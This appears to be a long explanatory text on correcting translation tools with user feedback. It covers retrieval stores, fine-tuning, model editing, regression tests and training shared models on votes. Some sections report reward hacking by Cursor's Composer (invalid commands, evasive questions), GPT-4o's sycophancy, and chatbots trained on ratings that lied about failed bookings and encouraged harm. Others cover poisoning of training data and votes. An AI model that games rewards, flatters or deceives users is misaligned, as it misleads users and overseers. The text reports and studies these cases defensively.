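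In 2026, one WMT track tested something close to a translation memory. Systems received sample sentences with their translations, but no glossary, and had to translate further documents with the same terms and style. They could extract a glossary from the samples or put the samples into a language model's prompt.

### Retrieving past corrections word by word

In another method, the model searches a store of examples for similar cases each time it chooses a word. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) built such a store for translation in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*.

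To build it, they ran existing translations through the model one word at a time. At each word, they saved the list of numbers the model used to represent the source sentence and the translation so far, along with the next word in the human translation. For the corrected German sentence, one entry would pair the model's representation of "I will be unavailable tomorrow" and *Ich werde morgen* with the next word, *nicht*.

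When the model translates a new sentence, the software compares its current representation with those in the store and retrieves the closest ones, called neighbours. It gives each neighbour a weight that shrinks with distance:

weight = exp(−d / T)

Here *d* is the squared distance between the two representations, and *T*, the temperature, controls how quickly the weight falls. The software adds up the weights for each next word and divides by the total, which gives a probability from the store. It then mixes this with the model's own probability:

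p(word) = λ × p_store(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

The developers choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by testing. At 0 the software uses only the model's own prediction, and at 1 it uses only the store.

In the earlier example, the model had written *Ich werde morgen* and gave *verfügbar* a probability of 0.5 and *nicht* 0.4. We will assume that the store contains three neighbours and *T* is 10. All the figures are invented.

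| Sentence in the store | Next word | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will be unavailable on Monday | *nicht* | 10 | 0.368 |
| We will be unavailable tomorrow | *nicht* | 20 | 0.135 |
| I will be available tomorrow | *verfügbar* | 20 | 0.135 |

The weights add up to 0.638. The two neighbours with *nicht* account for 0.503 of that, so the store gives *nicht* a probability of 0.788 and *verfügbar* 0.212. With λ at 0.5, the final probabilities are:

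- *nicht*: 0.5 × 0.788 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.594
- *verfügbar*: 0.5 × 0.212 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.356

The software now writes *nicht*, although nobody has corrected this exact sentence. With λ at 0.1, *verfügbar* would still score higher, 0.471 to 0.439, and the correction would have no visible effect.

The same method can also introduce errors. Suppose the store contains only the two corrections with *nicht*, and a user types "I will be available tomorrow". The model gives *verfügbar* a probability of 0.9 and *nicht* 0.02. But both neighbours are examples of *nicht*, so the store gives it a probability of 1, however far away they are. With λ at 0.5, *nicht* scores 0.51 and *verfügbar* 0.45, so the software inserts a negation that the user never wrote. A store of corrections therefore needs examples of correct translations too, and the software should probably ignore neighbours beyond a certain distance.

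Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method with large collections of ordinary translations, not with users' corrections. They gave a strong German–English news model a separate store of translations for each of five subjects. The BLEU score rose from 45.71 to 61.78 for legal texts and from 39.91 to 54.35 for medical ones. Across the five subjects, the average rose from 33.82 to 42.63 without further training. A store of news translations raised the average only to 34.89, so the content of the store mattered much more than the extra lookup.

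Speed was the main drawback. When the store contained billions of entries, translation took about a hundred times as long. *Nearest Neighbor Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) called this too slow for practical use. A store of corrections should be much faster to search because it would be much smaller. A thousand corrected sentences of 20 words each make 20,000 entries, compared with 5.7 million in the medical store.

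A correction takes effect as soon as the software adds it to the store, for everyone who shares that store. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the lack of retraining as an advantage of the method. Deleting the entries undoes the correction, and engineers can see which examples influenced a word. But the entries contain representations specific to one model, so the maker has to keep the original sentences and rebuild the store from them when it releases a new model.

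### Instructions that a language model reads each time

A chatbot's memory can store a correction as an ordinary sentence, such as "When you translate 'unavailable' into German, keep the negation". The correction applies from the next conversation onward, usually only for that user's account, and the user can delete it.

Studies of how reliably models follow such notes when translating are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from tests of glossaries in prompts, which are also instructions that a model may or may not follow. The results suggest that a capable model will usually follow the notes, but a small one often won't.

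The wording of the note also matters. "Don't forget *nicht*" could lead a model to add negations where they don't belong, while "Always use formal German" would also apply to messages to the user's children. A good note names the source words, the language and the situation. If the tool writes the note after a correction, it should show the text to the user, who can check whether it is too broad.

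Notes may also contradict one another as they accumulate. A memory that retrieves only the notes relevant to each request avoids some of these conflicts, but, like a glossary, it can miss a note that should have applied.

### Training a version for one customer

An organisation with many corrections can have its own version of a model. The maker collects approved pairs of sentences, sets some aside for testing, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the rest. If the copy passes, the maker sends the organisation's requests to it from then on. Gathering and checking the sentences may take weeks. Other customers see no change, unlike when a maker trains the shared model on everyone's feedback.

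RWS's *Democratizing MT with Language Weaver's new feedback editor feature* (2023) describes a commercial product of this kind. A company's employees edit translations of whole documents or single passages, and the system adapts the company's model using the approved edits. An administrator can set the software to automatically approve edits from people in trusted roles. RWS says the model will suggest an improvement when the same source text appears again, and that all the company's users benefit. It gives no measurements, so a customer should test whether corrections carry over to new wordings as well as to the same text. RWS acknowledges that one person's edits adapt a model slowly and therefore wants whole teams to contribute.

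The training can also happen after every sentence. According to *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019), the CasMaCat and MateCat projects adapted statistical systems this way before neural translation became dominant. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler then ran the first user study of this method with a neural system, reported in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (2017).

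Twenty-nine translation students corrected machine translations of patent titles and abstracts from English into German. In the adaptive version, the software trained on each correction before translating the next sentence. In the static version, its weights stayed the same. The students worked on 105 documents with 2,209 sentences. Two students corrected each document, one with each version, so that nobody could remember a sentence from the first attempt. The estimates below account for differences between students, sentences and days.

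| Measure | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | 61 |
| Students' rating before editing (0–100) | 44.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU, compared with the published German patent | 20.8 | 22.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The students were also about 4% faster with the adaptive version, but that could easily be due to chance. Practice made much more difference, since by the fifth day they were working about 29% faster than on the first. Most of their time may have gone into reading and thinking, which fewer keystrokes don't shorten.

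The benefit also varied among students. Karimova and colleagues give separate estimates for six students, and the largest gain in one measure of similarity between draft and correction was about five times the smallest.

The network in this experiment was tiny by today's standards, and its users were students. The 2019 study tested the idea again with experienced professionals, but comparable user studies with large language models are hard to find. Designers can reasonably expect users of an adaptive system to type less, but not necessarily to work faster.

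Fine-tuning can teach a model preferences that no glossary could express, such as a customer's preferred tone, but the customer loses control over single corrections. One edit may be too weak to change the output, and repeating it until the output changes may make other translations worse, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The maker can undo all the corrections by going back to an earlier version, but to remove one bad correction and keep the rest, it generally has to retrain the model without that correction. It should therefore keep the training sentences and a copy of every version.

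### Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning adjusts a model with many examples, while model editing tries to correct one answer by changing a small part of the network. In some editing methods, software looks for the weights that contribute most to the answer and calculates a change that makes the desired answer more likely. Others add a small memory module to the network. An edit can take effect as soon as the maker deploys the altered model, and it reaches everyone who uses that model.

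In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of editing language models, using questions the models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern had married. Researchers had reported success rates of around 96% for model editing, but in the paper's first experiment, the edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat gave the right answer only 38.5% of the time.

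Much of the gap came from how earlier researchers ran their tests. At each step, their software gave the model the correct previous words, so an early mistake couldn't lead to further ones. It also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. After one edit, a model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and then repeated his name twice. Another model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test would have cut this to "April 1st" and counted it as correct.

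Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off on Llama-3-8b. The success rate of edits made with ROME, a well-known editing method, fell from 95% to 48% when the model could finish its answer. A test with the cut-off would not detect the problem in a translation that restored the missing *nicht* and then added a sentence of nonsense.

Average success across the methods and three models fell sharply, to only about 10%, when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another. For Llama-3-8b, they also checked how well each method preserved the answers to unrelated questions.

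| Editing method | Corrected questions answered rightly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE, which adds a memory | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE, which adds a memory | 2.2% | 100% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% |

FT-M fixed the most answers but damaged nearly all the others. GRACE did no damage, but it hardly fixed anything.

In another experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to edit 100 answers in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch of edits worked well at first, but later edits undid many of them, and new edits worked less and less often.

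Single edits did little harm to unrelated answers, so the side effects aren't inevitable. The models were also small, the tests used factual questions rather than translation, and newer methods may do better. But editing failed most badly when corrections kept arriving, as they do in a translation tool. A mistranslated word also appears in far more contexts than the name of a photographer's husband.

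Undoing an edit is awkward too, because later edits start from the weights it changed. The safest way is to restore the original weights and reapply all the other edits. To fix one translation error for everyone, a maker would do better to use a glossary or a store of examples, or to include the correction in the next round of ordinary training.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Suitable for | Takes effect | Scope | To undo it |
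|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable text | A single message | Immediately | This output | Undo the typing |
| Stored phrase | Button labels, fixed warnings | Next request | Everyone who shares the table | Delete the row |
| Glossary | Names and terms with one right translation | Next request | Account or organisation | Delete the term |
| Translation memory | Contracts, manuals and other repetitive texts | Next request | Account or organisation | Delete the sentence pair |
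| Retrieval while translating | Many corrections in one subject | When the software has added them | Everyone who shares the store | Delete the entries |
| Stored instruction | Tone, and preferences that need explaining | Next conversation | Usually one account | Delete the note |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Thousands of consistent corrections | After training and tests, or after each sentence | Account or organisation | Go back to an earlier version |
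| Direct editing of weights | Experiments | After editing and tests | Everyone who uses the edited model | Reload the original weights and redo the other edits |

A maker can combine methods. A hospital's tool might let a nurse edit a letter immediately. It might also add a term to the glossary once a second person approves it, and fine-tune the hospital's model on the finished letters twice a year.

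### A regression test before release

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For the lost "not", the maker could put together five sets of sentences.

| Set | Example | The release passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected sentences | "I will be unavailable tomorrow" | The German contains the negation |
| New wordings | "She'll be unavailable tomorrow, so please ask Dr Weber" | The German contains the negation |
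| Similar sentences with another meaning | "I will be available tomorrow" | The German contains no negation |
| Earlier corrections | Sentences that previous releases fixed | They are still right |
| Ordinary text | 300 sentences chosen at random | Reviewers find no new serious errors |

The procedure is then fairly simple:

1. **Write the new wordings before making the change.** Keep them out of the training data, the glossary and the store of examples. Otherwise the test will show only that the tool can repeat what it has seen.

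2. **Translate every set with the old version and the new one.** Use the same settings as in the product and let the model finish each translation without help. If the output varies, run each sentence several times.

3. **Compare the results.** Software can find the sentences that changed and check for required terms. A bilingual person should then read the changed sentences without knowing which version is new. An average score isn't enough, since a translation that loses its "not" can still score well.

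4. **Decide what blocks the release.** One reversed meaning in a medical product should be enough. For a preference about style, the maker might accept a few failures if many more sentences improved.

5. **Add the new correction to the set of earlier ones.** Run the whole test again whenever the model, the glossary or the instructions change, even if the change has nothing to do with this correction.

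The size of the random sample depends on how rare an error the maker wants to catch. If a change damages 1% of all sentences, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it damages one in a thousand, the maker needs about 3,000 sentences for the same chance. Software can set aside translations that are identical in both versions, so there is less to read.

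If the new version fixes the original sentence but fails on the new wordings, the correction is too narrow, and a glossary entry or more varied examples may help. If it adds *nicht* when translating "I will be available tomorrow", the correction is too broad. In that case, the maker should keep the old version running and can give the people who reported the error a stored phrase or a glossary entry in the meantime.

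## Training the shared model on user feedback

A tool's maker can fix the lost "not" for everyone by training the shared model on feedback from all users. This is also the riskiest use of feedback, because a mistake or a hoax can reach every user too.

### From a click to a new model

Companies that have described this process follow roughly the same steps.

1. **Log the feedback.** The software saves the source text, the translation, the user's response and the version of the model. Most users don't respond at all. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that people who used Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart to about one answer in a thousand.

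2. **Filter and sample.** The maker removes personal data and unsafe text, then picks a varied selection of what is left. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the chatbot characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software discards near-duplicates, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is. A translation company could cap each contributor or language pair in the same way.

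3. **Turn the feedback into training material.** A correction needs little work, since the English sentence and the corrected German one already form a training example. A complaint has no replacement text, so someone or something has to write it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) revise unsatisfactory answers on the basis of what the user said next. For votes, the maker usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like.

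4. **Train.** With corrections, the training program makes the corrected words more probable, as it did with the original examples. With a reward model, the shared model writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty often keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one.

5. **Test on separate texts.** The maker runs a regression test on material that played no part in the training.

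6. **Try it on some users.** In an A/B test, software randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Nie and colleagues typically give each version 10% of the traffic for a week. The maker then releases the new version to everyone or drops it.

Even when every step works, users still see a channel without visible effect.

### Code suggestions at Cursor

Some of the clearest gains come from Cursor, a program for writing software. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

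Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so training teaches the model to stay silent when it estimates a lower chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

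The resulting model, released in 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79. They got roughly the same amount of useful help with fewer interruptions. A translation tool has less to gain from making fewer suggestions, because someone who asks for a translation expects to get one.

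In 2026 Cursor applied the method to Composer, a model that follows instructions to edit code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the programmers' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

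The model also learned two ways to score well without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor's software threw out training examples that contained an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples then didn't lower its score. Later it learned to respond with questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

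No translation company appears to have published live results like these. The closest evidence comes from eBay, where Kreutzer and colleagues found that star ratings were useless as a reward but search queries improved word choice. They measured this on stored data rather than on live users.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations with Meta's chatbot to predict which answers users would give a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

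They then trained three otherwise identical versions, giving hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

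Users gave the chatbot up to 28% more hearts, but it became less helpful by Meta's own measure, and its safety score fell. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version that gave more weight to hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. A translator sometimes has to ask whether "my colleague" is a man or a woman, and this kind of reward would discourage the question.

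Nie and colleagues saw the same problem in their later work on Meta's chatbot characters. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer or a friendly farewell, but not to a request for clarification. Nie and colleagues therefore did not use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward. Their main reward came from trained annotators, and the predicted reactions only helped to select example answers for the model to imitate.

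With this approach, seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those users did. Neither is a good measure of accuracy, since a translation app that needed three attempts at every sentence might also increase how much its users did.

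Version 12 was the exception, with use per active user falling by 2.9% in the live test. The reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, a higher rate than for any successful version, but in only 43.7% on Meta's internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

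There is some evidence of this in translation too. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate colloquial subtitles at the Chinese video company Bilibili. As training changed the model's translations, they became less like the ones the reward model had learned to judge, and the results were poor. Makers should therefore collect new judgements of the model's output after each round of training instead of relying on an old reward model.

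### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

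OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an April update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

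A small change in a model's weights can reverse its behaviour. Suppose a user writes *Ich werde morgen verfügbar sein* for "I will be unavailable tomorrow" and asks a chatbot whether the German is right. Such a change could determine whether the chatbot points out the missing *nicht* or praises the user's German.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 30% |
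|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the error | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Praises the sentence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The better answer wins as long as thumbs ratings carry less than 25% of the weight. Two new signals that both favoured praise, each with a weight of 15%, would therefore pass if tested separately, but using both would make the worse answer win. OpenAI has not published its weights, and memory and recent data aren't reward signals, so the real interaction was probably more complicated.

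In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy and that user feedback had probably amplified it, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone were the cause. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

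Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers.

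The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, so a good result was to be expected. A live test should include at least one measure that the training did not reward, such as the number of errors of meaning that bilingual reviewers find.

OpenAI first limited the damage on Sunday night, 27 April, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block a release over problems such as deception and unreliability even when the A/B results are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish each update's known limitations.

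### Models that learn to mislead

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that training a model for approval can teach it to lie (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

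In one of the four settings, users asked the chatbot for help booking a ticket, and the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to identify those users from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice.

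Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to have another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The second was to mix in standard safety training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.

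No one has shown that this method produces the same behaviour in a live product, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. Han and colleagues' test with real users produced needless goodbyes rather than lies. But they also rewarded their model for helpfulness and safety, and harm to one user in fifty could easily go unnoticed in an average.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic. They think a model's tricks are less likely to go unnoticed with real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done will object, which turns each trick into a kind of bug report. This is convincing for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, but much less so for translation, whose users often can't read the result. Rewarding a model whenever users copied a translation would train it to write German that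 looks good to people who can't read German.

### Vandalism and planted translations

Some users send bad feedback on purpose. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

It is often hard to tell afterwards whether anyone planted an error. In January 2016, Google Translate was turning the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the evil land in *The Lord of the Rings*. "Russians" became "occupiers", and the surname of the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, became "sad little horse". The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error* suggested that people protesting against Russia's operations in Ukraine had inserted the terms. Google told the newspaper that the terms had arisen automatically. Gizmodo noted that users could suggest translations, but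 said this was supposedly not the cause.

Both explanations may be partly right. The software looked for patterns in large numbers of existing texts (Fortune, 2016). If enough Ukrainians wrote "Mordor" online where a Russian text had "Russian Federation", the system could have learned the insult without anyone using the suggestion box. According to Slator's *Amazon, Twitter, Facebook Machine Translation Research*, researchers at those three companies and the University of Melbourne later showed that attackers could quite easily make translation systems produce false or slanderous text by planting material in the training data. A maker that removes its correction button to keep vandals out therefore still has to check the text it collects from the web.

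In September 2018, someone tried to insert malicious code, threats and pornography on translatewiki.net, a site where volunteers translate software. The attempts failed, but they exposed a weakness, and the Wikimedia Foundation stopped taking in new translations, including those from honest volunteers, until it had added security checks.

Votes can also teach a model false information. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single user could achieve with only ordinary prompts and votes. They trained small open models on a mixture of normal feedback and the attacker's. In a multiple-choice test about false financial news, one model picked the falsehood 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still picked the falsehood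 73% of the time.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 training examples came from the attacker, an invented fact appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions with far fewer malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to teach it something new. If that holds for translation, a vandal would have more trouble introducing "Mordor" than making the model choose an insulting synonym already in its vocabulary. The researchers simulated the whole process, and commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

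### Defences and what they cost small languages

Makers can combine several defences, but most of them work best in languages with many users.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs speakers of a small language |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor history (more weight for people whose past corrections were right) | Accounts created for one attack | Nobody may be available to confirm their first corrections |
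| Agreement among independent users | Lone vandals and honest slips | A second person may never correct the same sentence |
| Rate limits | One person flooding the system | The few active volunteers soon reach the limit |
| Held-out tests | Damage that the test sentences cover | There may be few test sentences, or none |
| Staged release | Damage to everyone at once | The trial may include too few of them for a fault to show |

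Requiring reviewers to agree can also exclude minorities within a large language. Austrians call January *Jänner*, while most Germans say *Januar*. Suppose one reviewer in ten is Austrian, only the Austrians approve *Jänner*, and a correction needs three approvals from five randomly chosen reviewers. A correction to *Jänner* would pass less than 1% of the time, although it is correct for an Austrian reader. The maker could ask Austrians to review Austrian corrections, but then it would have to know where its reviewers live.

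Training may not require strict agreement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements matched a test set of unanimous judgements 70.9% of the time, and one trained on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair matched it 71.0% of the time. Agreement mattered much more in the test set, because single opinions were too inconsistent to show whether training had helped. A maker with only a few Fulfulde speakers could therefore train on individual corrections and double-check only the test sentences. However, these annotators were judging how engaging an answer was, not whether it was accurate. The result also may not hold for coordinated votes, which don't tend to cancel out as honest disagreements do.

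**Rate limits** are the most direct answer to Hillel and colleagues' finding, because they cap the number of malicious votes, not just their share. But a weekend of corrections organised by a language community looks much like an attack. With a limit of 50 a day each, ten volunteers would have needed about 15 weeks to submit the 52,600 contributions that Fulfulde received. A maker could raise the limit for groups it knows, such as a university department or a language association.

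**Contributor history** has a similar flaw if the maker measures reliability by how often a person agrees with others, because the Austrian who keeps suggesting *Jänner* will look unreliable. A fairer method is to mix in some sentences whose correct translation a qualified speaker has already settled, and judge contributors on those. An attacker can still build up a good record before submitting bad translations, so trusted contributors need limits too.

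Held-out tests have to cover each language separately. Meta's chatbot characters sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards English replies. After Meta added examples to correct this, the failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. Somebody was likely to notice the problem because Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. For a small language, a fixed minimum of perhaps 200 test sentences would be much safer than a number proportional to its traffic, which might be zero.

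**Staged release** requires enough users. Even with a million prompts for each version, Han and colleagues' 9.7% rise in hearts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). With 100,000 prompts, even the 28% rise, from about 100 hearts to 128, would not have been significant. A language with a thousandth of the traffic would have had 1,000 prompts and about one heart for each version, too few for an A/B test to show whether the new model is better or worse. The maker has to pay bilingual people to compare the old and new translations of the same sentences. If it can't find any, it can keep the old model for that language.

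## Sorting, repairing and answering reports

Suppose a clinic uses a translation tool to text its patients in German that Dr Weber will not be available tomorrow. The tool drops the *nicht* ("not"), so patients read that the doctor will be available. One of them finds the door locked and writes to the tool's maker: "Your translation is wrong. I came for nothing." The patient is right, but the maker can't do much with this message because it doesn't identify the sentence or the clinic. Other patients may also have already complained about the same text.

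Somebody has to fill in any details missing from the report, judge how likely and how serious the error is, and ask a competent speaker to check the translation. If it is wrong, the maker has to repair it, test the repair and tell the patient what happened.

### Recording the context and merging duplicates

When a user files a report from inside the tool, the software can attach most of the context itself: the source text, the output, the model version, any glossary that applied, and the screen where the translation appeared. The user only needs to add what the software can't record, such as the purpose of the text and whether anyone has already acted on it.

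The patient has a text message and has never opened the tool. A form for outsiders should accept a screenshot, a link or a quotation, and ask where the person saw the text. The maker can then get the English original from the clinic. Rejecting incomplete reports would mostly turn away people who were harmed by an error without ever using the tool.

Software can easily merge reports about the same source text and output. A reviewer may find that "Dr Weber will be unavailable" and "The lift is unavailable until Monday" went wrong in the same way. It makes sense to link these reports but keep both sentences, because each will be useful for testing the repair.

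A merged report should preserve what each person said. If twenty people found a sentence clumsy and the twenty-first missed an operation because of it, a summary based on the first complaint would leave out the missed operation. The maker also needs to know how many different people complained and, if possible, how many saw the translation without complaining.

### How far to believe a report

Some reports are mistaken, and a tool's maker can estimate how many. Suppose 10% of the tool's outputs are wrong, and users report 30% of the wrong outputs they see and 3% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, each seen by one user, 100 are wrong, and users report 30 of them. They also report 27 of the 900 right ones. So 30 of the 57 reports, or about 53%, point to a real error.

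Users are ten times as likely to report a wrong output as a right one, but there are nine times as many right outputs, so wrong outputs receive only slightly more reports in total.

Now suppose two users see each output and decide independently whether to report it. Both will report 9 of the 100 wrong outputs (100 × 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.81 of the 900 right ones (900 × 0.03 × 0.03). Two reports therefore mean a 92% chance of an error, and by the same reasoning three mean 99%. In general, each independent report multiplies the odds of an error by ten:

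odds after *n* reports = odds before × (0.30 / 0.03)ⁿ

The odds start at 1 to 9, then become 10 to 9, 100 to 9 and 1,000 to 9. The starting odds matter a lot, as the table shows for tools of different quality with the same users.

| Share of all outputs that are wrong | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |

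A maker should therefore not require the same number of reports in every language before checking a problem. If a tool often fails in Fulfulde, one report from a Fulfulde speaker is enough to justify a check, and the maker may never receive a second. In German, where the tool is usually right, most single reports may be false alarms. The share of false alarms will also rise as the model improves, even if users are as careful as before.

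The calculation leaves out people who saw the translation and did not report it. Each such person makes an error somewhat less likely, multiplying the odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72. If ten users saw a translation and only two reported it, the chance of an error falls from 92% to 45%. This applies only to people who could have noticed the error, so the silence of an English speaker who can't read German is not evidence either way.

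**Shared misunderstandings** are a more serious problem because they make reports less independent. The German word *eventuell* means "possibly", but many Germans learning English assume it means "eventually". If a tool correctly translates *Ich komme eventuell morgen* as "I may come tomorrow", several of them could report the same imaginary error.

Suppose that half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones look wrong to users, and that each user reports 60% of the outputs that look wrong and none of the others. Users still report 30% of wrong outputs and 3% of right ones, so one report still means a 53% chance of an error, but this time the second and third reports don't raise that chance.

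| Reports | Wrong outputs, per 1,000 | Right outputs, per 1,000 | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, who reports | 30 | 27 | 53% |
| Two users, who both report | 18 | 16.2 | 53% |
| Three users, who all report | 10.8 | 9.7 | 53% |

The maker knows from the first report that the output looks wrong, and further reports only confirm this. Real reports probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence from one another.

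**Collusion** can do similar damage even when it is rare. If a group sends three false reports about one in a thousand correct outputs, the chance that an output with three reports is wrong falls from 99% to about 74%. If the group targets one in a hundred, it falls to 23%.

The maker can limit both problems by asking reporters for a reason, and by counting reports that share a cause as one. For example, if five complaints about a translation arrive within an hour of a popular post about it, the maker learns little more from them than from the post. A speaker from outside the group can then judge the complaint. The defences against organised abuse of training data also help.

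The rates in these examples are invented. A maker can estimate its own rates by having bilingual people check a random sample of outputs, then counting how many of the correct ones and how many of the incorrect ones users had complained about.

### Ranking by harm

A maker needs to sort its reports by how much harm an error could do, as well as by how likely the error is. If it sorted them by likelihood alone, a menu that three people found awkward would come before a medicine leaflet that one person thought was wrong.

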